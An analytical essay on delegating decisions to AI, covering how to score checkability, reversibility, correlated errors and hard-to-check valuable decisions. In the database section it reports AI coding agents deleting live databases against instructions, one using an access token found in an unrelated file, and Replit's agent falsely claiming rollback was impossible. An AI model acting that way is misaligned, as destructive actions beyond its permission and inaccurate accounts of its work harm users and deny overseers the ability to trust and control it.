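| Measure | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per check | Less than a tenth of what delegation saves | From a tenth up to the full saving | More than the saving |
| Feedback delay | A day or less | Up to three months | Longer |
| Ground truth | A fact settles the matter whichever way the decision went | A fact settles some cases | No fact settles it |
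| Noise | Catches at least 99% of known mistakes, with few false alarms | Catches 70% to 99% | Catches fewer, or nobody has measured it |
| Bulk | A program can check every case | People can check a sample | Too few cases to sample |

The next table applies the scores, again with invented costs and catch rates.

| Measure | $40 refund | Code change covered by tests | Ten-year research programme |
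|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per check | 2: ten cents against a $5 saving | 2: cents, once someone has written the tests | 1: a $5,000 review against a $50,000 saving |
| Feedback delay | 2: minutes for most claims | 2: minutes for behaviour that the tests cover | 0: years |
| Ground truth | 1: a returned lamp settles a paid claim, but refused customers may disappear | 2: the tests can run whether or not the team merges the change | 0: nobody sees what the rejected programme would have found |
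| Noise | 1: catches about 95% of mistakes | 1: tests can reject sound code or miss a fault | 0: nobody can measure the catch rate |
| Bulk | 2: a program can compare every claim with the records | 2: a program runs the tests on every change | 0: one decision in ten years |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The total can be misleading when one measure scores very low. A program that judged research proposals by their length would be cheap and instant and could handle any number of them. It would score 6 out of 10 but give no information about which proposal was best. A zero for ground truth or noise should therefore count as a warning, however high the total.

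The shop could raise its score for ground truth by paying a few refused claims chosen at random. The institute would have to change the decision itself, for example by funding several two-year pilots before committing the remaining eight years. This would shorten the delay and let it compare some of the programmes it would otherwise have rejected without trying them.

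## Can one tell in advance whether a decision can be undone?

An organisation that sorts decisions by reversibility has to judge, before it delegates, whether it could undo each one. People and AI agents have mistaken irreversible decisions for reversible ones and vice versa.

### Undoing, compensating and living with the consequences

Undoing an act puts things back as they were, as when an employee restores a deleted file. Compensating for an act leaves it in place and makes up for the loss, usually with money. Undoing the consequences means removing everything that followed from the act, which is often impossible. If a shop's agent publishes a customer list by mistake, the shop can take down the page and pay damages, but it can't recall the copies strangers have made.

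All of this depends on time. Tomašev and colleagues class financial trades, deleted databases and external emails as irreversible, but each usually has a short period before the point of no return. A trader can cancel an order until somebody accepts it, and some email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the sender clicks. If mistakes come to light at a steady rate, the chance of catching one in time is

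*d* = 1 − e^(−*W*/*τ*),

where *W* is how long the decision stays reversible and *τ* is the average time before anyone notices a mistake. With a 48-hour window, a company catches 98% of mistakes that take 12 hours on average to notice, but only 25% of those that take a week. A window is therefore long or short only in relation to the feedback delay.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 on trades it could stop making but could not reverse. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's program for sending orders to exchanges still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when an order was complete. Knight moved that counter in 2005 and didn't test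 the function again.

Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on its eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. On 1 August the eighth server started running Power Peg, which kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders became 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. It lost about 7% of the combined value of those positions, and also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

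Knight could close the positions only by trading in the other direction at whatever price the market offered. It also could not undo the effects on other traders. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some people got worse prices than they otherwise would have.

Knight could have fixed the mistake before it lost any money. Its systems began sending staff emails that mentioned a Power Peg error at 8:01 that morning, and the market didn't open until 9:30, but nobody acted on any of the 97 emails. Once trading had gone wrong, Knight tried to reverse its decision by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them run Power Peg too. Undoing a change means making another one, and Knight made this one in a live market with no written procedure for incidents.

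### Databases that agents deleted

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, although he had told it not to change code without permission (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked. Lemkin suspected that the agent had invented its answer or didn't know the options (Fortune, 2025). The Stack found that Replit's documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover.

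A case from April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and its cloud provider published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. The main events ran over one weekend:

- On Friday 24 April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database. This took nine seconds.
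- On Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its founder, Jer Crane, spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.
- On Sunday evening, the head of Railway, the cloud provider, restored the data within an hour from internal emergency backups, according to Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026), a Greek newspaper report.

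Crane complained in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent had sent its command directly to Railway's servers, where deletion took effect immediately with "no way to undo it". The command had also hidden the customer's backups from view, but Railway kept separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

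The same deletion could be undone for two days if made by one route and seemed final if made by another, until it turned out that Railway could reverse it after all. Nobody could have worked this out from the command alone. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes the agent as writing afterwards that deleting a volume was the "most destructive, irreversible action possible", and that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. What a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted, but this deletion was reversible and did affect more than the test environment. The recovery came too late for the customers who had turned up on Saturday.

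Two months earlier, the engineer Alexey Grigorev had similar luck. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) gives his timeline, and Fortune (2026) also covered the case. He was using Claude Code to run Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems using a file that lists what exists. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform began to create everything again. While clearing up the duplicates, the agent loaded the old file and ran a command that destroyed the live course platform instead, along with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had bought faster support that night, which added about 10% to his bill.

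A hidden copy doesn't always exist. According to Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July, and backups saved only part of the data. Grigorev hadn't fully tested his backups but assumed they would work. A successful practice restore is the best advance evidence that a deletion can be undone, provided the backup doesn't disappear along with the original.

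### Teaching machines to recognise irreversible steps

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, have tried to turn reversibility into something an agent can estimate. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the situations an agent can still bring about with those it could have brought about by doing nothing. If the agent's action leads to state *s* and doing nothing would have led to state *b*, the penalty is

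(1/*N*) × Σ max(0, *R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*)),

where the sum covers all *N* possible states *x*, and *R*(*b*, *x*) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the faster the agent could get from *b* to *x*.

Suppose a database holds two customer records with no backup, and each is either kept or deleted. That makes four possible states, and an agent that has done nothing can reach them all. For simplicity, let *R* be 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 for any other. Deleting one record puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Deleting both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. A cruder test, which checks only whether the agent can return to the starting state, gives the same penalty in both cases, so an agent that had deleted the first record would have no reason to keep the second.

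The comparison also needs the right baseline. An agent that measures every change against the starting state has a reason to stop people from making changes. An agent that measures against a world in which it never acted may complete a useful task and then undo the benefit. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems in small simulated worlds by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. But their method requires knowing which states can be reached from which others, and nobody can write that down for a company's computer systems.

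In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues estimate reversibility from experience. They train a neural network to guess which of two moments from the same run came first. If the order is always obvious, as with a whole glass and a broken one, the agent probably can't go back. In simple artificial tasks, agents that used this estimate learned to avoid side effects completely. It also helped in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. But gaps in the data would mislead the network. If nobody ever restored a database in the runs it learned from, it would treat every deletion as final, which is the mistake Replit's agent made.

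The evidence is thinner for language-model agents. Pochampally's scenarios varied reversibility, but too few pairs differed only in that respect. *WorldBench* (2026) tests the related skill of making a requested change without altering anything else. Agents often found the right file but also altered others nearby, and the best model scored no more than 50% when it had to both make the change and leave everything else alone. This matters for reversibility because an agent that doesn't know what it has changed is unlikely to know what to restore.

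Heo and colleagues (2026) propose a possible remedy in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*. Before any action that changes something, their agent predicts the effect, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests each one with read-only checks. It proceeds only if the checks confirm none of the suspected errors. This method did better than stronger comparison systems that had extra reasoning time and worked examples. In the PocketOS case, one obvious suspicion to test would have been that the live system used the same volume. However, the method tests whether an action is right, so an agent could confirm that a deletion was the intended one without learning whether anyone could reverse it.

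### Making decisions reversible by design

Reversibility depends so much on the surrounding system that an organisation can often make a decision reversible by changing that system, though this has drawbacks. The cases also show how each safeguard can fail.

| Safeguard | What it does | Cost | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Restores an earlier state | Storage and practice restores | Grigorev's snapshots disappeared with the database |
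| Delayed execution | Leaves time to cancel | Waiting, and storage in the meantime | Railway's delay didn't cover commands sent directly |
| Spending limit | Stops the losses before anyone has noticed | Some legitimate actions stop too | Knight's limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders |
| Staged release | Exposes a few servers or users at a time | Slower release, with old and new versions running together | Knight installed in stages but didn't check each server |

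Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. Its positions grew by about $150 million a minute on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted after about a second. At the same rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $140,000. The account also held positions from other sources, so a hard stop might sometimes have interrupted ordinary business, but the firm could have afforded many such interruptions.

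Delay suits deletions better than trades, because few people need data to disappear today, whereas waiting two days can change the price of a trade. Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to commands sent directly. PocketOS and Cursor had given the agent written rules against destructive actions, but these did not prevent the deletion. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice, and that the systems an agent calls must enforce the limits.

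Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night a program restores a copy of the database, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to confirm that the copy works. He has also turned on protection against deletion, though anyone with access can turn it off. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reads every plan and runs the commands himself, so he no longer saves time by delegating this work.

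### When the delegation itself is hard to undo

Even if an organisation can reverse every decision, it may be unable to take back the authority to make them. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund claims a day, and a clerk can settle 50. The shop employed 20 clerks before it handed refunds to an agent. Two years later it employs three, who deal with disputes. The shop can still correct any refund for a couple of dollars, but if it switches the agent off, 850 claims a day go unanswered until it has hired and trained new staff. The remaining clerks may also have become worse at routine claims, and customers now expect an answer in seconds.

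The FAA requires that aviation systems not depend so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has weakened, that people can no longer recover from an emergency or operate the systems by hand. *HAIF* lets a team hand any task back to a person, which assumes that the team still has someone who can do it.

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight suspicious growths during bowel examinations. Doctors then did some examinations with AI and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4%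 of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors had never delegated the diagnosis, so keeping formal authority may not be enough to preserve a skill. But the study was observational, and other things changed too. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with AI they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before, so heavier workloads or a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall. The study included 19 experienced doctors, and its results may not apply to trainees, who might never acquire the skill. It also did not test whether detection recovers once doctors stop using AI. If a few weeks of practice restore the skill, a clinic can still easily reverse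 its decision to use AI.

Some of these losses don't matter. Telephone companies no longer keep staff who can connect every call by hand, and nobody wants them to. The ability to reverse a decision is worth paying for when the agent might fail, its supplier might withdraw it, or its mistakes might take years to appear. The shop could leave 5% of claims to clerks, which would cost about 5% of the saving from delegation. That would give one clerk full-time practice, but the shop would still lack the other 19. To learn how long a return to human decisions would take, the shop could switch the agent off for a day each quarter, much as Grigorev restores his database every night.

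The research institute can't rehearse in this way. If its directors let AI choose one ten-year programme, they can in principle choose the next one themselves, but by then some of the people who last made such a choice will have retired.

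## Can many low-stakes decisions add up to a high-stakes one?

Most schemes for sorting decisions rate them one at a time. Dayos scores each type of IT request, and Tomašev and colleagues treat criticality and reversibility as properties of a single task. Any of these schemes would rate a refund as low-stakes. But one agent may handle a million refunds a year, and a single fault can cause errors in thousands of them. Whether the total harm stays small depends on how often the mistakes share a cause.

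### How shared mistakes change the total

Suppose an agent makes *N* decisions, gets each one wrong with probability *p*, and loses the shop an amount *l* each time. The expected loss is *N* · *p* · *l*, whether or not the mistakes are related. The variance, which measures how far the total can stray from that figure, is

*N* · *p*(1 − *p*) · *l*² · [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*],

where *r* is the correlation between mistakes in any two decisions. It is 0 if a mistake in one case says nothing about the others, and 1 if the agent gets all the cases right or all of them wrong. The part before the square bracket adds up the separate decisions, and the bracket accounts for the links between them. Because a million decisions form about 500 billion pairs, even a weak link matters.

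If a shop processes a million refunds a year with a 1% error rate and loses $10 per mistake after recoveries, its expected loss is $100,000. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is about $1,000, so the shop can predict its yearly loss to within a few percent. If the correlation between errors on any two refunds, *r*, is 0.01, the expected loss is the same but the standard deviation is about $99,500. The million refunds then carry about as much relative risk as 100 independent ones.

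Even the standard deviation doesn't show how bad a bad year would be. All three patterns below have an expected loss of $100,000.

| Pattern of mistakes | Loss in a normal year | Loss in a bad year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | About $100,000 | Hardly different | $1,000 |
| 1-in-100 chance of a fault that makes 10.9% of refunds wrong | $90,000 | $1.09 million | $99,500 |
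| 1-in-5,000 chance of a fault that makes 71% of refunds wrong | $98,600 | $7.1 million | $99,500 |

Both faults give the same correlation, *r* = 0.01, so a shop that knew only that and its error rate couldn't tell whether to prepare for a loss of $1 million or $7 million.

Correlation also makes a track record less informative. If an agent gets 50 of 1,000 refunds wrong, its error rate can be estimated at 3.6% to 6.4% only if its mistakes are independent. With *r* at 0.01, the range widens to roughly 0.5% to 9.5%, and a fault that hasn't happened yet doesn't show up in the record. Christiano's low-stakes setting avoids the problem by assuming that people can retrain the system before its mistakes add up.

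### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An agent makes all its decisions with the same model, prompt and set of records, so its errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. Spreading the work over several models helps only if they fail on different cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one collection of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another collection the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. More accurate models may therefore offer less protection against each other's mistakes. Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since certain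 wrong answers are more tempting than others.

Voting is less useful when models make the same mistakes. For 98.4% of the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

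If every model in a pool gets a question wrong, nobody can find the right answer by voting or by picking the most promising model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a preprint from the company KAIKAKU, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs of models implied only 2.3%. As with the two refund faults, how often everything fails together can't be worked out from pairwise figures. Because the estimate rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a wrong answer key would also make all 67 models look mistaken.

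Averaging one model's repeated answers has a similar limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models (2026)* reports that a small model's repeated estimates scatter almost independently around its typical answer to a question. Averaging removes the scatter but leaves the error in the typical answer. On one set of questions, pooling 15 models did not reduce their systematic bias, though it would have cut the bias almost fourfold if the models' biases had been independent.

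How alike two models are also depends on the task. On 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)*, the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. On the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models (2026)*, the figure for Claude and Gemini was 0.12, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. The two papers may have tested different versions of Claude and Gemini, but an organisation can't assume that two models are independent because they have different brand names.

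All these studies compare different models on the same question, but the *r* in the formula measures how one system's mistakes on different cases are related. Leaderboards don't show this, so a shop would have to estimate it from its own records, for example by checking whether mistakes cluster in particular weeks or types of claim.

### When every employer uses the same screen

Relying on a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing malfunctions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire must choose from the same ranking as the first, so one misjudgement near the top can hurt both. Ranking the candidates itself would give the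 second firm an independent judgement.

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that rank job candidates using either a shared algorithm or their own judgement. They prove that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own judgement and that each firm gains by adopting, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would do better if neither used it. The algorithm can be only modestly more accurate, since two firms sharing a nearly perfect ranking would both hire well. A firm that assessed only its own decision to adopt the algorithm would not notice that both firms end up worse off.

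The worry for job applicants is that every employer will reject them. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls it a systemic failure when every system fails the same person, and compares how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, which has applicants play online games and then recommends or rejects them. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four, compared with the roughly 3% expected if decisions were independent at the vendor's average rejection rate of 41.8%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected for all ten.

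A likely reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor session can hurt their chances with several employers. Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. No applicant was rejected by all of them, but a person would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

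Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a common algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without work however the firms choose. Once one firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up moves to the top of the next firm's list. They take more seriously the objection that firms lose the benefit of many opinions, but argue that one algorithm combining those opinions could do as well, if anyone can build it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds that the welfare loss is bounded in its model of a hiring market.

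The argument about jobs works because the number of places is fixed. It doesn't cover refunds, loans or benefits, where an organisation judges each person against a standard and can wrongly refuse everyone. Hedden and Raghavan themselves note that a fixed pass mark would change the result.

### Robodebt

The Australian government made such a mistake with its Robodebt scheme, which from July 2015 sought to recover welfare payments that people had supposedly received in error. The scheme used income averaging, which, as The Conversation explains, spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

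Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits from January to June. Averaging that income over the year assigns A$13,000 of it to the months on benefits and produces a debt the person doesn't owe. The same error affects anyone with irregular work, so the mistakes were far from independent.

By November 2019 the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business's report on the royal commission's findings. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the number at 443,000, an average debt of about A$3,900. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. It also reduced the debts calculated by income averaging to zero.

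Each notice was small relative to a national budget but not to someone living on benefits, so whoever rates the stakes has to ask whose loss counts. Reversing the debts also didn't undo their effects, and the commission found that the scheme had made many people feel like criminals.

The mistake was easy to discover. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the commission's report, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years. Passages of the report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia show that the government also left recipients to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, which put the burden of checking on the people least able to bear it.

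### The Flash Crash

Programs that share no code can also fail together if they react to one another. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close down 348. The fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traces the sequence of events.

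According to passages quoted by Mother Jones (2010), a large trader started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were together worth over $4 billion. Each minute, the program sold contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, took many of the contracts and quickly passed them on. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. For example, using invented numbers, if traders passing the same contracts around raise the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program raises its sales from 900 a minute to 3,600, although no new buyer has appeared.

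The high-frequency traders typically held no more than three or four thousand contracts, according to a passage of the report reproduced in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This kept each firm's risk down but gave it a reason to resell its contracts quickly. The limits therefore didn't protect the market as a whole, and may have added to the selling.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders found the regulators' explanation unconvincing, and in *Crash Cart* Bart Chilton, a commissioner of the futures regulator, said there was "no one culprit". After the crash, regulators set price bands for individual shares and barred trades outside them. The bands work regardless of how many programs are selling or why.

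### Are people's mistakes any less alike?

People make shared mistakes too. Clerks learn from the same manual, and managers follow the same fashions. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite lenders whose methods of judging credit converged and then failed together when the economy worsened. Robodebt began when officials chose a bad method.

An AI system should therefore not be judged against a standard of independent mistakes. If the shop's clerks' mistakes had a correlation of only 0.002, a fifth of the agent's, their million refunds would still have a standard deviation of about $44,500. Moving from clerks to the agent would then roughly double the standard deviation, whereas it would multiply it by a hundred if the clerks' mistakes were independent.

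The available evidence suggests that people differ from one another more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented job applications to 108 large American firms, and found that rejections followed the pattern of independent decisions almost exactly. The experiment probably makes human employers look more independent than they are, because the researchers designed the applications to be equally appealing. Real candidates are not equally appealing, so employers who judged well would reject some of the same people.

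People also work more slowly than automated systems, and some object. A clerk who sends twenty notices a day and hears twenty complaints can question the rule before it reaches 400,000 people. Robodebt reduced human investigation, and the Royal Commission into it recommended better ways for frontline staff to pass on what they see.

### Limits, audits and a second model

The simplest remedy is a limit on total exposure, which stops the agent once its payments or actions pass a set amount. The shop handles about 2,740 refunds a day, so a fault that makes 10.9% of them wrong costs about $3,000 a day. Stopping the agent after a week would hold the loss to $21,000, compared with $1.09 million over a year. The limit has to stop the agent automatically, which Knight Capital's did not do. It also catches only the kinds of mistakes it counts, so a cap on payments would not stop an agent that wrongly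 refused honest customers.

Organisations need limits for the whole group of agents as well as for each one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk (2026)* argues that failures among agents built on one base model have a correlation close to one, so a bank should add up the agents' possible losses without any discount for diversification. Other companies may depend on the same model. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy (2026)* rates it low or manageable today but forecasts that it will grow as more firms rely on a few providers.

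Audits of a random sample work unusually well against shared faults. Suppose the shop checks 50 refunds a day and stops the agent if it finds three or more mistakes. The fault would trigger the alarm on its first day about 92% of the time, while a normal error rate of 0.9% would cause a false alarm on about one day in a hundred. At five minutes per refund, the audit takes about four hours a day. Scattered mistakes are much harder to find this way, though they do less damage. The auditor must not share the agent's fault, as another AI model might, and must have the authority to stop the agent, which many critics of Robodebt lacked.

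Using several models helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)* reviews an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, the gain from combining models was less than half of what it would be if the models' mistakes were independent. A shop can also divide the refunds between two models without voting. If mistakes by different models are half as correlated as mistakes by the same one, the standard deviation falls from $99,500 to about $86,000, which is a modest gain for running two systems.

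*The Self Driving Portfolio (2026)*, which describes a team of AI investment agents, warns that 21 methods that look different can amount to "a single hidden bet" if they share a model. It suggests adding ordinary optimisation programs that don't use a language model. But mixing systems doesn't correct a bad instruction, so five unrelated models told to average incomes would have sent the same false debt notices.

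The organisation can rate the policy as well as the single decision by asking how much it could lose if the agent got everything wrong until someone stopped it. For the shop, that is about $192,000 if a fault lasts a week and $27,000 if it lasts a day, compared with $10 for one refund. Quick checks therefore lower the stakes of a policy but not of a single decision. A policy can also be harder to reverse, because a shop that can easily correct one refund may be unable to contact and repay 100,000 customers.

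Changing an agent's model or prompt affects all its later decisions at once, so the change deserves its own rating. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* recommends independent review of base models, prompt templates and tool definitions for this reason. A shop might let its agent pay refunds without approval but require that each new version of the agent be approved by a person and tested on a few hundred old claims before it handles new ones.

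## Are the most valuable decisions also the hardest to check?

An organisation that follows the graduated order leaves the decisions that are hardest to check until last. If those are also the most valuable decisions, the organisation has to wait for most of the benefit of delegation, which gives it a lasting reason to abandon the order.

### Why valuable decisions tend to be hard to check

As with the ten-year research programme, feedback on strategy, research direction and public policy is slow, and nobody sees how the alternatives would have turned out. People also often disagree about what counts as success. Suppose a city council builds a tram line instead of widening the ring road. Ten years later it can count passengers and cars, but residents who wanted quiet streets and residents who wanted shorter drives will judge the same counts differently. A refund decision is easier to check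 because the shop and the customer agree on what a damaged lamp is.

Decisions that are hard to check are often valuable because they govern many smaller ones. An institute's choice of research programme, for example, determines which hundreds of experiments it will run. A strategy can also stay profitable because it is hard to check. If everyone could quickly tell that it works, rivals would copy it and the advantage would disappear.

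### What remains after the checkable decisions have gone

Part of the apparent link between how valuable a decision is and how hard it is to check comes from looking only at the decisions that people still make. Suppose a company makes 100 major and 900 minor decisions a year, and half of each kind are easy to check. AI then starts making nine in ten of the checkable ones.

| | Major decisions | Minor decisions |
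|---|---|---|
| Before: easy to check / hard to check | 50 / 50 | 450 / 450 |
| Left to people: easy to check / hard to check | 5 / 50 | 45 / 450 |
| Share hard to check, before | 50% | 50% |
| Share hard to check, among those left | 91% | 91% |

Of the major decisions still on a director's desk, 91% are hard to check, and the same is true of the minor ones. Value and checkability were unrelated at the start and still are. If she looks only at the major decisions, she may wrongly conclude that important decisions are hard to check by nature. To test for a real link, she would have to compare major decisions with minor ones and include those that AI already makes.

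The effect still matters in practice. At the start, half of the company's potential gain from delegation came from hard-to-check decisions. Now 91% of the remaining gain does, so the pressure to delegate them grows each time the company succeeds in delegating easy-to-check ones.

Catalini, Hui and Wu, whose formula for the cost of a check appeared earlier, also predict that the price of any work people can measure will fall towards the cost of the computing it takes. They expect income to then go to people who work on what nobody measures, or who accept liability for what AI produces. They call this "measurability-biased technical change". A translation whose price falls from $200 to $2 is as useful to its reader as before. So high pay for strategists would show that strategy is scarce, not that it does more good than translation.

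### Valuable results that are cheap to check

Some very valuable results are easy to check. A proof assistant can check a proof that took mathematicians years to find. Software can measure a chip layout's wire length and signal delays, and check whether it breaks the factory's rules, before anyone makes the chip. A faster database query may save a large company millions of dollars, and a test can confirm the improvement in minutes. The stakes in running an electricity grid are enormous, but feedback takes seconds because the grid's frequency drifts as soon as supply and demand diverge.

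In each case the check covers a question that somebody has already framed. A program can confirm that a chip layout is fast but not that customers will want the chip.

Small decisions can also add up to more than large ones. With the invented figures used earlier, each delegated refund is worth about $4.70, so a shop that handles a million refunds a year gains about $4.7 million. Letting AI choose the research programme, a decision made once in ten years, was worth $114,000 even in the favourable version. A single strategic decision can be worth more than a million refunds, but only if a better choice greatly improves the outcome.

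The first widely adopted AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code. Catalini and colleagues attribute this to how quickly people could check the results, often in seconds. According to Wei's verifier's law, tasks that are easy to check are also the easiest for AI to learn. Low demand for AI on decisions that are harder to check would therefore not show that those decisions are worth less.

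### Wentworth and Christiano on checking and producing

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have long argued about the more general claim that checking work is easier than producing it. The answer matters because many of them hope to hand alignment research itself to AI. Paul Christiano, who proposed the low-stakes setting, thinks checking is typically easier. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people overrate how often this is true.

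Wentworth traces the belief that checking is easy partly to computer science. Computers can quickly check solutions to the class of problems called NP, and most experts believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve. But NP problems are easy to check by definition, so they aren't evidence that checking is easy elsewhere. When Wentworth buys a fridge, for example, he can't write down a test that would tell him which one best serves his long-term interests, so he couldn't check a proof that one of them does.

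Wentworth sees the same problem in ordinary goods. A desk and screen can leave someone with a sore neck hours later, although nothing seemed wrong in the shop. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same of outsourced alignment research, which could be bad in ways its buyers don't know to look for.

His opponents reply that he has changed the question. People can tell that a chair is comfortable or a bottle watertight without being able to make one. A chair with a hidden flaw is still a good purchase if the buyer would have built a worse one. On this view, delegation requires only that delegating and checking turn out better than doing the work oneself, even if checking is hard.

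Christiano and Wentworth debated this in 2022, in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a proposal to build AI that helps with alignment research. Christiano argued that recognising good work is far easier than producing it in mathematics, and often in physics and computer science, but not much easier in fields where everything rests on complicated judgements. He placed alignment somewhere in between. Wentworth answered that the gap is large in fields where people have found precise definitions for the things they care about, and that alignment has none yet. Christiano replied that recognising a good definition is itself easier than inventing one.

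Wentworth also argued that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page proposals that look good to a reviewer would actually be good, because being good is a further, complicated condition. Another participant gave illustrative numbers. Perhaps 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would persuade a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, so a system that picked at random among the persuasive texts would almost never pick a correct one. More time helps the reviewer, but the participant guessed that 2¹⁵⁰ texts would still persuade an expert who studied them for five years, and only about one in a quadrillion of those would be correct.

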